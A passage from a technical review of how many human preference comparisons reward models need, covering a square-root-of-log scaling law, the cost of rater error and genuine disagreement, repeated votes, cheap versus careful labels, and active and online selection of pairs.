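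The penalised model kept about 4% of the features with 800 comparisons and 7% with 3,200. These percentages don't measure how many features matter, because the researchers weakened the penalty as the data grew, which allows the model to keep more features.

Some projects deliberately reduce the number of unknowns. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes each user's taste as a mixture of a few shared reward functions, so 40 answers from a new user are enough to estimate the mixture. Using more shared functions can capture a person's taste more precisely, but estimating the mixture then takes more answers. The method also needs many more labels from other people to learn the shared functions.

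### The square-root-of-log law

In Zhu's theory, comparing two answers helps to score every other answer, because all answers share the same weights. Aouad and colleagues assume nearly the opposite, that a comparison gives no information about answers outside the labelled pairs. They ask what is the most that any policy could gain from $M$ comparisons.

In their model, every possible answer has its own true reward, drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of all answers suitable. The policy sees the results of the $M$ comparisons and picks a suitable answer, but it may move only a KL divergence of $K$ from a starting policy that knows nothing about the rewards. Its average gain over that starting policy is at most

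$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

For large data sets, the attainable gain therefore grows roughly as the square root of $\min\{\log M, K\}$. The smaller term limits the gain, so adding labels helps little when the policy has to stay near its starting point, and further training helps little when there are few labels.

The proof bounds the gain twice, first using only the KL budget. A standard inequality from information theory limits the gain to $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for any positive $t$. This bound is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

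The second bound uses only the data. $M$ pairs contain at most $2M$ different answers, and on average at most $2pM$ of them suit the prompt. For any unlabelled answer, the best guess is the average reward, so choosing one gains nothing. The policy can therefore do no better than to find the best suitable answer among those labelled. Let $Z$ be that answer's lead over the average, or zero if it has none. Then

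$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]} \le \mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big] \le (1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

The first step uses Jensen's inequality, and the second replaces the largest term with the sum of all the terms. Taking logarithms, dividing by $t$ and choosing the $t$ that minimizes the bound gives $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. The logarithm appears because the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

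A simple plan comes close to this limit. The plan is to compare each of about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers with all the others, then pick the highest-ranked one that suits the prompt. A million comparisons are enough to rank 1,414 answers. Because $\log\sqrt{M}$ is half of $\log M$, the plan's gain is within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the limit for large $M$. If raters make random errors, the same upper limit holds, and the gain from a similar plan still grows in the same form.

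Suppose a project increases its data from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000, with $p$ close to 1 and $K$ not the limit. The logarithm doubles from 6.9 to 13.8, so the predicted gain rises by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 41%. (Keeping the 1 and the 2 in the exact expression gives 38%.) Another thousandfold increase, to a billion, would raise the gain by a further 22%. By the same formula, the millionth comparison adds about 1/1,400 as much as the thousandth.

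Further labels help more when few answers suit a given prompt. With $p = 0.01$, going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons raises the limit by 80%, though from a lower starting point. Aouad and colleagues treat $p$ as a crude measure of how well labels on some prompts carry over to others, so this result fits the idea that more data stays useful when requests vary widely.

### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the rater. They took 1,000 prompts from users of the Arena site and generated 600 answers to each, which made 300 separate pairs per prompt. They then trained a reward model on some of these prompts. They had this model choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score (the rater's score) that its choices reached. They also tried a method that approximates reinforcement learning by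 giving more weight to high-scoring answers.

The researchers then compared four possible shapes for the growth in that score, each with a free intercept and slope. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation that each shape explains, for four of their ten settings. In the noisy settings, random errors changed about a third of the labels.

| Reward model and labels | Method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
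|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, exact | Best-of-$n$ | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | Best-of-$n$ | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | Best-of-$n$ | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, exact | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root. The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ is much weaker. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fitted slightly better for the smallest model, while with exact labels, statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger models. The choice matters little for planning, since under either curve a project has to multiply its number of labels to get another noticeable improvement. Reward-model accuracy on summaries seems to follow a similar curve, since it rose by about the same amount with each doubling of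 human labels.

The fits do not confirm the 41%. A free intercept lets the curve start at any height, so the measured percentage gain can differ from the formula's. The explanation behind the formula is also uncertain. Choosing the best of 8,192 answers corresponds to a $K$ of about 8. If $p$ were close to 1, this $K$ would stop the predicted ceiling from rising beyond about 1,500 comparisons. The measured gains kept growing up to 300,000 comparisons, so that ceiling alone can't explain them.

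### What the law assumes

The proof requires that whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about the quality of the answers. If a program first discards poor answers, or if earlier labels guide the choice of later pairs, the bound no longer applies. The law therefore describes pairs chosen at random, and a project that chooses its comparisons well may do better.

Independent rewards are an even less realistic assumption. In the model, labels on some answers can't help to judge others, but reward models are useful mainly because they generalize from labeled answers to new ones. The experiment depended on such generalization, since none of the answers to the 128 test prompts had appeared in the training pairs. If a reward were a weighted sum of a few features, as in Zhu's theory, enough comparisons would reveal the weights and only $K$ would limit the gain. Real reward models probably fall between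 these extremes, and the experiments suggest that their curves can still look like Aouad's.

All the labels in these tests came from one reward model, and even the noisy labels had only random errors. People also disagree about what makes an answer good, and they can share the same biases. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and full policy training to future work. They also enlarged their dataset only by adding prompts, with 300 pairs for each. The benefit of further comparisons might shrink sooner in a project that keeps labelling new answers to the same prompts.

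### Better data on a flat curve

Under the square-root-of-log law, a project with 100,000 comparisons would need about 1.1 million in total to raise its predicted gain by 10%. When the curve is this flat, better methods or better data can help as much as a very large number of extra labels.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained the same kind of reward model on almost every popular open preference data set, separately and then all together. None of these models matched the one trained on the paper's own curated mixture, and the paper concluded that simply accumulating pairs does not improve reward models. Because the data sets differed in content as well as size, the results don't isolate the effect of adding more pairs.

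Projects can also get more from the pairs they already have. *ResponseRank* used the four human judgments on each MultiPref pair to train a reward model that scores the two answers further apart when the annotators agreed more. The model matched the standard method's final score on RewardBench 2 with about 30% fewer pairs, and scored three points higher with all of them. A project that collects only one judgment per pair would have to pay for more to use agreement this way. *ResponseRank* also tested response times, which cost nothing to record, on the theory that people decide faster when their preference is strong. These did not help, possibly because the annotators also had to explain their choices, which obscured how long the decision took.

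## Rater error and real disagreement

Two people may choose different outputs because one of them made a mistake or because they want different things. An agreement rate doesn't separate these causes. A project can make up for mistakes by buying more labels, since mistakes average out over enough comparisons, but stable differences between people remain however many labels it buys.

Asking the same people twice helps separate rater error from real disagreement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot answers to questions they had once asked. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of their pairs again and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called that answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, though with so few pairs that gap could be chance. Differences in taste between people can't explain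 these changes, because each person was compared only with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two public data sets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, and found that the typical rater, not just a careless few, routinely gave inconsistent answers to similar prompts.

### What a noisy comparison is worth

A comparison gives a full bit of information only if the rater always picks the better output. If the rater picks it with probability $p$, and nothing is known about the pair beforehand, the information is

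$$I(p) = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

One comparison provides 0.53 bits of information when the better output wins 90% of the time, 0.19 bits at 75% and 0.03 bits at 60%. A comparison at 90% therefore provides as much information as almost three at 75%, or about 18 at 60%.

The cost in labels follows from a similar calculation. Suppose careful raters would prefer A with probability $p$, and random errors then reverse a share $e$ of the labels. A now wins with probability $\tilde p = (1-e)p + e(1-p)$, so its lead over an even split shrinks:

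$$\tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

Chance variation in an average of $n$ labels falls as $1/\sqrt n$, so measuring the smaller lead with the same relative precision takes about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels.

| Labels reversed at random | Useful share of the sample | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 36% | 2.8 times |
| 25% | 25% | 4 times |
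| 30% | 16% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 4% | 25 times |
| 45% | 1% | 100 times |

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves a bound for language models that contains the same factor. With $d$ parameters and $n$ comparisons, the trained policy falls short of the best one by at most an amount proportional to $\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{d/n}$, if the data cover the relevant answers well. To keep the bound the same as $e$ rises, $n$ has to grow in proportion to $1/(1-2e)^2$.

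Their method also corrects the training loss. If $\ell(a,b)$ is the usual DPO loss for preferring $a$ to $b$, they minimise

$$\frac{(1-e)\,\ell(\text{chosen},\text{rejected}) - e\,\ell(\text{rejected},\text{chosen})}{1-2e},$$

which on average equals the loss on error-free labels. The correction needs an estimate of $e$. It removes the bias that errors cause, but the bound still has the factor of $1/(1-2e)$, so the extra labels are still needed.

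### Agreement rates by task

Nobody can observe $e$ directly, but agreement between raters gives a rough estimate. If two raters each make independent mistakes at rate $e$, they agree with probability $a = (1-e)^2 + e^2$, which rearranges to

$$(1-2e)^2 = 2a - 1.$$

When two options are equally popular, $2a-1$ is also the kappa statistic. So if all disagreement comes from random mistakes, kappa is the useful share of the labels. At 73% agreement, 2.2 times as many labels would then be needed as with perfect raters, rising to 3.8 times at 63% and about eight times at 56%.

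Recent studies have added agreement figures at the low end of the range. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to judge pairs from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, and their choices matched the original labels 56.1% of the time. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), raters chose among three labels to compare replies by simulated caregivers to people with dementia. The figures for InstructGPT and for Anthropic's own raters come from *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024).

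| Task and study | Who agreed with whom | Options | Agreement | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful continuations, Ziegler and colleagues | Two labellers | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| Reddit summaries, Ziegler and colleagues | Two labellers | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| Reddit summaries, Stiennon and colleagues | Two labellers | 2 | 72% | 0.44 |
| News summaries, Stiennon and colleagues | Two labellers | 2 | 67% | 0.34 |
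| Assistant's answers, InstructGPT | Two labellers | 2 | 73% | 0.45 |
| Helpful and harmless chat, Bai and colleagues | Crowdworker and researcher | 2 | 63% | 0.26 |
| The same chat data, Wu | New rater and original label | 2 | 56% | 0.12 |
| Persuasive arguments, *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Two raters | 2 | 56% | 0.12 |
| Dementia care, *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | Three raters | 3 | Kappa only | 0.52 |

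Like kappa, the last column corrects for chance, so tasks with different numbers of options can be compared. On this scale, choosing the same one of four summaries 46% of the time is equivalent to choosing the same one of two 64% of the time. For comparison, kappa was 0.47 for CH-Wang's long answers and 0.71 to 0.86 for the deliberately unequal pairs of agent transcripts.

Persuasiveness is probably the clearest case of real disagreement in the table. Raters agreed 58% of the time both on the pairs of arguments that a language model had scored closest together and on the pairs it had scored furthest apart. If they had disagreed mainly because the arguments were close in quality, they should have agreed more often on the pairs with larger gaps. But the model may have measured something other than what persuades people.

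### What happens when researchers flip labels

Accuracy alone can make reward models look more robust to wrong labels than they are. Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels in four public preference datasets and trained four kinds of reward model on each. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. If a model's peak was 70%, keeping 95% of it leaves 66.5%, but keeping 79% leaves about 55%, which is close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

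In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 0.843 on RewardBench with clean labels, 0.804 when a quarter of the labels were random and 0.757 when half were. A random label is often right by chance, so far fewer labels were reversed, perhaps a quarter in the noisiest case. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) reports that reversing 40% of labels in direct preference optimisation lowered accuracy from 63.6% to 55.2%, which removed more than half of the model's lead over chance.

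Moderate noise barely lowers accuracy when a project has plenty of labels, because accuracy rises slowly as comparisons are added. With 25% of labels reversed, 64,000 comparisons are about as informative as 16,000 clean ones. At Stiennon's rate of 1.1 points per doubling, losing those two doublings would lower accuracy by about 2.2 points. A project with only a few hundred comparisons doesn't have the spare labels to absorb such a loss. The same reasoning may explain why the square-root-of-log law still fitted when Aouad and colleagues changed 33.6% of their simulated labels.

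Noise affects the size of score differences more than their order. If random errors reverse 25% of labels, a response with a three-point lead wins only 73% of comparisons instead of 95%, so the reward model learns a lead of about one point. A true one-point lead shrinks to about half a point. The ranking stays the same, and so does pairwise accuracy. Shen's models showed this effect, with predicted probabilities moving towards 50% as noise rose. On UltraFeedback this improved calibration, because models trained on the unaltered labels had been overconfident.

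Wu measured both effects by reversing up to half of the labels in Anthropic's data. Reversing 10% lowered a small reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. But the average gap between its scores for chosen and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were reversed. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the gap halved at about 33%. The small model's scores also became more closely tied to length. When Wu used reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers, the benefit shrank as more labels were reversed, and at 50% there was none, although the models' own scores for the answers they picked kept rising. A team that checks only pairwise accuracy could miss most of this damage.

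As the error rate in the labels rises, the trained policy gets worse slowly at first and then quickly. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained policies for Reddit summaries and helpful dialogue on labels from a simulated rater. They measured the win rate, which is how often the gold reward model preferred the trained policy's output to the starting policy's. Below a 30% error rate, ten more points of error lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the policy at a 45% error rate but made it worse at 50%. Increasing the KL penalty did not generally help, but filtering out low-confidence pairs helped with some types of noise.

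These steep losses match the multiplier. Raising the error rate from 10% to 20% cuts the value of each label to a little over half, while raising it from 40% to 45% cuts it to a quarter. Most of the published error rates that Gao, Alon and Metzler collected are between 20% and 40%, so some projects are close to the point where small improvements in labelling bring large gains.

### Mistakes on close pairs

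Errors on close pairs should do less harm than the same number spread at random. Choosing the worse of two nearly equal outputs gives the reward model a label that is only slightly wrong. The Bradley–Terry model also allows for such choices. If the true difference in score is 0.1 points, it predicts that the worse output will win 47.5% of comparisons, and those wins are the evidence that the scores are close. A reversed label on a clear pair provides no such evidence. When careful raters would choose A 90% of the time, reversing 25% of labels at random raises the number needed to measure A's lead about ninefold, compared with fourfold on an even pair.

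*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) notes that people are more likely to make mistakes when the outputs are close in value. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the chance of an error as depending on the content of each pair, instead of using one rate for all pairs. Comparing answers to different prompts can widen the gap in value, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows that under simple assumptions this would raise the share of correct labels.

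The simulations by Gao, Alon and Metzler imply that pairs with close scores can alone produce error rates of 20% to 30%, even if raters aren't careless. One simulated rater chose between outputs with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula, and a setting controlled how random the choices were. By interpolation between their settings, a rater whose choices matched the probabilities predicted by the gold model's scores would pick the lower-scoring output about 21% of the time for summaries and 29% for dialogue.

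Wang, Zheng and colleagues looked for bad labels in Anthropic's data. They trained ten reward models on it and sorted the pairs by how much higher, on average, the models scored the chosen answer than the rejected one. They then trained a new model on each tenth of the sorted data. Models trained on the lowest fifth, where the original ten mostly preferred the rejected answer, did worse than chance. Models trained on the next fifth, where the gap was near zero, did about as well as chance. In one of these close pairs, both replies to a request for a running plan just asked what kind the user wanted. The close pairs wasted labelling time but did little harm. Reversing the labels on the lowest fifth made those pairs useful for training.

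In two experiments, Gao, Alon and Metzler found that random errors and errors concentrated on close pairs did similar harm at equal error rates. But to make the rater that erred mostly on close pairs wrong 30% of the time on summaries, they had to make its choices almost nine times as random as for a 5% error rate, so many of its errors must have fallen on clearer pairs too. At low error rates, where the two types of error differ most, neither did much damage.

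Wu's results contradict the argument that errors on close pairs do little harm. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward model's signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left most of it intact. Wu attributes this to close pairs contributing disproportionately to what the model learns. But the experiment reversed every label in the chosen group, which teaches the model the wrong rule. A rater who can't decide gets about half of the close pairs right, so the errors partly cancel. The argument therefore applies to indecision, but not to a shared bias such as preferring the longer of two similar answers.

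Asking raters to explain their choices may not catch these mistakes. In a separate experiment, Wu showed raters the answer they had rejected, told them they had selected it and asked why it was better. The raters failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. This suggests that people can sincerely defend a choice they didn't make, though the 91% isn't an error rate for labelling projects, which don't swap answers.

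### Three votes on one pair, or three new pairs

A project can reduce mistakes by having three people judge each pair and keeping the majority choice. If each errs 25% of the time, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3(0.25)^2(0.75) + (0.25)^3 \approx 0.156.$$

Suppose the project can collect 900 judgments. Three votes on each of 300 pairs give labels with 16% errors, which the multiplier makes equivalent to about 142 error-free comparisons. One vote on each of 900 pairs gives labels with 25% errors, equivalent to about 225 error-free comparisons, or 59% more. This advantage shrinks as raters become less careful, but under this formula it never falls below a third.

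Taking a majority discards the difference between a unanimous vote and a split one. The three votes provide 0.45 bits of information if the project keeps them all and 0.37 bits if it keeps only the majority. Single votes on three new pairs would provide 0.57 bits. Training on the degree of agreement, as *ResponseRank* did, can recover some of the information lost by taking a majority.

Collecting three votes per pair becomes the better purchase when pairs are expensive to produce. At the same 25% error rate, this happens once preparing a pair costs more than about 1.25 times as much as one judgment. Language models generate pairs of answers for almost nothing, but a physical robot may need minutes to record each run. Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues (2010) noted in *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers* that, with cheap crowdsourced labels, preparing an item can cost considerably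 more than labelling it. They found that repeated labelling helps some models but not all, and that repeating labels only for carefully chosen items generally works better than repeating them for every item.

Direct evidence on whether to collect more votes per item or cover more items comes from tasks other than reward learning. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) predicted how panels of people would label the emotions in recorded conversations. On three data sets, the second extra vote on an item improved predictions 32% to 38% as much as the first extra vote. Spreading a fixed number of votes over more items worked better than concentrating them on fewer in all 15 settings, and the difference was significant in 14.

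Dorner and Hardt (2024) similarly prove in *Don't Label Twice* that, for deciding which of two classifiers is more accurate, one label on each of many items is better than majority votes on fewer. Evaluation can also require many judgments. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives a rule that telling two systems apart takes about $2.63/\delta^2$ judgments, where $\delta$ is the distance of the win rate from one half. A win rate of 56% would require about 731. A small project could therefore use more judgments to confirm an improvement than to train for it.

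Repeated votes are still needed to measure how much people disagree, because new pairs can't show this. A project can repeat just a small sample, as Ziegler's team did with one query in twenty.

### Cheap labels or careful ones

A label with a 10% error rate is worth about 2.6 labels with a 25% error rate, since (1 − 2 × 0.10)² / (1 − 2 × 0.25)² = 0.64 / 0.25 = 2.56. A rater who cuts errors from 25% to 10% by reading more slowly therefore saves the project money if each label takes twice as long, but not if it takes three times as long.

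Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested this kind of choice on multiple-choice and reading questions converted into yes-or-no tasks. A small language model produced the cheap labels, and the careful labels were the correct answers. They assumed that a cheap label cost a tenth as much as a careful one. They trained Llama-3 8B on the cheap labels first and then on the careful ones.

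| Budget, in careful labels | Best share of cheap labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 100% | 70% |
| 257 | 90% | 77% |
| 1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| 4,097 | 0% | 87% |

Only cheap labels could be bought in large enough numbers for the model to learn the task on a small budget, but using only careful labels worked best on a large one. With a budget of 257 units, the best mixture was 90% cheap labels, which took roughly half of the money.

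Random errors can't explain why the cheap labels lost their advantage. According to the multiplier, labels at a tenth of the price should be the better buy at any budget, unless more than about 34% of them are wrong. But the small model tended to make the same mistakes on similar questions, and a larger model can learn such mistakes as if they were part of the task. More labels from the same source increase confidence without removing the error. People who share a shortcut cause the same problem, as Ziegler's labellers apparently did when they rewarded copied sentences.

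With stronger pretraining, label quality mattered more relative to quantity. On a broad knowledge test, 256 to 1,024 careful labels elicited most of Llama-3 70B's knowledge, but did not reliably do the same for the 8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o-mini reached about 92% after roughly a dozen. These tasks have right answers that the models had partly learned already, so the label counts don't carry over to human preferences. Still, there is less reason to accept bad labels when a model needs only a few.

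Collecting more preference data has the same limit. *Skywork-Reward-V2* added 12 million unchecked pairs to a smaller starting set, and its reward models hardly improved. After checking and filtering, 290,000 pairs were enough to train an 8-billion-parameter model that beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Each human label cost $0.10 to $0.70 and took ten seconds to five minutes.

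### When people want different things

Extra votes and careful reading cannot remove disagreement between people who know what they want. Suppose half of an assistant's users like short replies and half like long ones. Each person values their favourite at 3 points, a medium reply at 1 and the opposite extreme at −3. When short and medium replies are compared, people who like short replies choose the short one 88% of the time, and the others choose it 2% of the time. The medium reply therefore wins 55% of the time overall and, by symmetry, does equally well against long replies.

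A single reward model fitted to everyone's choices ranks the medium reply first. A policy trained on it gives every user a reply worth 1 point to them, when each could have had one worth 3. More comparisons from the same people would only make this ranking more certain. If the split is less even, the model can instead rank the majority's favourite first, regardless of what the others prefer.

Such a group also produces low agreement, which a project team could mistake for carelessness. If a share $s$ of people hold the minority view on a pair and everyone makes mistakes at rate $e$, agreement $a$ between two people satisfies $2a-1 = (1-2e)^2(1-2s)^2$. When the same person answers twice, only mistakes matter, so $2a-1 = (1-2e)^2$. With 20% mistakes and a 30% minority, people would repeat their own choices 68% of the time but agree with each other only 53% of the time. Comparing the two figures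 can show how much of the disagreement is real.

Methods for cleaning data can erase a minority's preferences. The ten reward models that Wang, Zheng and colleagues used to find wrong labels had all learned from the same data, so this method would treat a consistent but unusual preference as an error. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* suggests that methods for choosing which pairs to label may also struggle with labels from a crowd, which can mix several distinct preferences. Adding millions of forum votes brought no lasting improvement on subjective tests.

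A project can preserve disagreement by recording the share of raters who chose each output. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) calls these soft labels and notes that they have improved predictions in several settings, though majority labels remain more common. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains reward models to predict a standard deviation as well as an average score, using four data sets with several labels per pair. Many data sets don't have enough human labels per pair for this. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) had to use reward models as artificial voters in one of its four data sets, and in another, most pairs had only one human label.

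A 60% share could still mean either that 60% of people firmly prefer A or that everyone is nearly indifferent and picks A 60% of the time. Separate reward models would help only in the first case, and they divide the labels. At Stiennon's rate, training two models on half of the comparisons each would lower each model's accuracy by about 1.1 points. That small loss is worth accepting only if the groups really differ.

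A full reward model for each person would need far too many comparisons from each. Low-rank reward modelling, which *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* describes, estimates only where each person falls along a few shared dimensions of taste. The theory in which error depends on $d/n$ suggests that describing a person with five numbers, instead of 2,048 weights on a small language model's features, would cut the comparisons needed per person by a factor of about 400. The 2025 reward-factorization method uses the same idea and needed 40 answers from a new user.

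Those 40 answers have to come from one person, so other people's labels can't average out that person's mistakes. If new users were as inconsistent as the people who faced the same choices again after three days, and their changes of mind were random, 40 answers would be worth only about 14 error-free ones.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* needed no comparisons from a new user because it used what an assistant had stored about that person. Its 87 participants supplied 821 usable judgments, or about nine each, on answers written with and without their stored memories. The researchers used the 291 pairs with a clear preference. A language model scored each pair on about a dozen qualities, such as whether an answer made unwarranted assumptions about the user, and the researchers used the comparisons to set the weights. For people whose comparisons it had not been trained on, the reward model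 predicted 72.8% of choices, against 59.6% for a language model asked to choose directly. Because the weights are the same for everyone, the reward model can learn from the comparisons how people in general want an assistant to use personal information, but not that one person minds it more than another.

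## Choosing which comparisons to ask for, and when

A project can get more from a fixed number of labels by changing when it collects them or which comparisons it asks for. With online collection, people label new outputs as the policy changes, while active selection means choosing the pairs whose labels should improve the reward model most. Many experiments combine the two, which makes it hard to tell which one reduced the number of labels needed.

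Online collection helps because training changes which answers need judging. Suppose one answer in a thousand from the starting policy opens by flattering the user. Five thousand pairs from that policy contain about ten flattering answers, probably too few to show how much people dislike them. If the reward model overrates flattery, training may raise the share to half of all answers, and ten new pairs then contain about as many examples as the first 5,000 did. In Ziegler's experiments with human labels, online collection helped on summaries but not on the style tasks.

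Active selection can work even if the policy never changes, but it needs an estimate of where the reward model's predictions are uncertain. A common method is to train several reward models on the same labels from different random starting points. Their predictions agree on comparisons that the labels have already settled and differ on the rest.

### One selection step

Suppose the policy writes four answers to a question about removing a wine stain. A and B give the same advice in different words, C is off topic, and D adds a long safety warning. Three reward models all score A and B at 3 and C at 0, but score D at 1, 3 and 5. The Bradley–Terry formula turns these scores into the chance that a rater prefers the first answer in each pair.

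| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Variance | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 bits |
| A over C | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0 bits |
| D over C | 73% | 95% | 99% | 0.013 | 0.10 bits |
| A over D | 88% | 50% | 12% | 0.097 | 0.32 bits |

The program requests a label for A and D, the pair with the highest variance, though B and D would do equally well. The average prediction alone couldn't distinguish A and D from A and B, because it is 50% for both pairs. All three models predict a tie between A and B, so a label on that pair couldn't favour one model over another.

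The last column measures how much a label should reveal about which model is right. If $H(p)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about a choice with probability $p$, then

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} H(p_i), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the three predictions. The first term is the total uncertainty about the rater's choice. The second is the part that would remain even if we knew which model was right.

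If the three models start out equally credible and the rater picks D, Bayes' rule cuts the first model's credibility from 33% to 8% and raises the third's to 59%. If the rater picks A, the reverse happens. Large systems usually skip this calculation and train every model on the new label, which has a similar effect.

### More than tenfold fewer labels from a simulated rater

In March 2026, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind combined online collection with active selection. Their policy, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model already trained on written examples, worked through prompts on writing, coding, mathematics and many other subjects in batches of 64. It wrote 16 answers to each prompt, which make 120 possible pairs. An ensemble of 100 small networks, all attached to one large reward model, predicted the choice on every pair, and the program sent the rater the pair whose predictions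 had the highest variance. The ensemble added less than 5% to the reward model's size. After each batch, the reward model and the policy both took small training steps, so the next answers came from a slightly better policy.

One prompt asked whether a remark about getting water from foods such as lettuce and melons was positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which leaves the rater nothing to decide because both mean the same thing. The highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", which are different answers the rater can choose between.

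All the labels in the experiment came from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback. It scored both answers and then picked one at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model. The same reward model also evaluated the results, by comparing each trained policy with the starting policy on 1,000 new prompts. By that measure, fewer than 20,000 labels did as well as 200,000 collected offline, all on answers from the starting policy.

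The team also tested two intermediate methods to see where the saving came from. One collected labels online but picked two of the 16 answers at random. The other retrained everything from scratch after every 25,600 labels. The paper plots the results of all four methods but gives no figures for the intermediate two, so the tenfold saving can't be divided into exact shares. Asghari and colleagues call both the gain from online learning and the gain from selection "enormous". The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review, notes that both intermediate methods helped but neither matched the best method.

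Within online collection, the difference between random and selected pairs is fairly clean evidence that selection helps. The version that selected pairs also had a more complex final layer, but that layer did not improve the other methods. The difference between offline and online collection is harder to interpret because the training procedure also changed. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. The normal training signal for an answer is the predicted chance that it beats its rival, minus one half. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive constant to this signal, which prevented the collapse. Without it, they had to go back to an earlier policy or train more slowly, and both gave worse results. Some of the apparent benefit of fresh labels therefore depends on the added constant.

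At 20,000 labels, the method that retrained periodically had not yet retrained, so it was still the same as offline collection. The main comparison therefore can't show how much a project would gain from collecting its labels in a few large rounds.

### Selection without a changing policy

An earlier experiment by several of the same researchers better isolates the effect of choosing comparisons. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) kept the policy, Gemini Nano, fixed. Gemini Nano wrote 100 answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best. With a simulated rater, the best selection rule matched the results of 30,000 randomly chosen pairs with about a tenth as many labels.

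That rule picks one reward model at random from an ensemble of ten and takes the answer it scores highest. It then keeps picking models at random until one scores a different answer highest, and asks the rater to compare the two. Both answers have some chance of being the best, so the rule concentrates labels on answers the finished system might give. Online collection does this too, so selection and online collection may save some of the same labels, in which case their separate savings can't simply be multiplied.

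Choosing the pair with the highest variance, as Asghari's team later did, worked very well at first but then fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suspect that the rule used labels on answers already known to be poor. In the 2026 experiment, the policy itself improved, so the 16 candidates would have included fewer poor answers. That might explain why the same rule did so well there, though neither experiment tests the explanation.

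Asghari and colleagues estimate that earlier active methods gave two- to fivefold gains, on a narrower range of prompts. These gains are hard to reconcile with the tenfold saving in the 2024 paper, and the difference shows how much the estimate depends on how methods are compared. Savings are usually larger when measured at a high level of performance, because random collection improves performance slowly by then.

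### The projected thousandfold saving

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels collected by their method would match a billion collected offline. They did not measure this. They fitted the following curve to each method's win rate after $n$ labels and extended it:

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}.$$

Each method has its own $a$ and $b$. Setting the two curves equal shows that the number of offline labels needed to match $n$ online labels grows as $n^{b_{\text{online}}/b_{\text{offline}}}$. For the saving to rise from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at a million, that exponent has to be about 2.2. If it were 1.8, the saving at a million would be about 230-fold, so a modest error in the fitted values of $b$ changes the estimated saving by a factor of several.

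The offline curve also has to remain accurate at up to 5,000 times the 200,000 labels in the main comparison. It lets the win rate approach 100%, which is implausible for prompts with a short correct answer. If the starting policy already correctly answers "Positive.", no amount of training can make a rater prefer the new answer every time. Results for pairs chosen at random may also follow a different curve, such as the square-root-of-log law. The measured saving of about tenfold is much better supported, though only for this simulated rater.

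### Near-ties or clear differences

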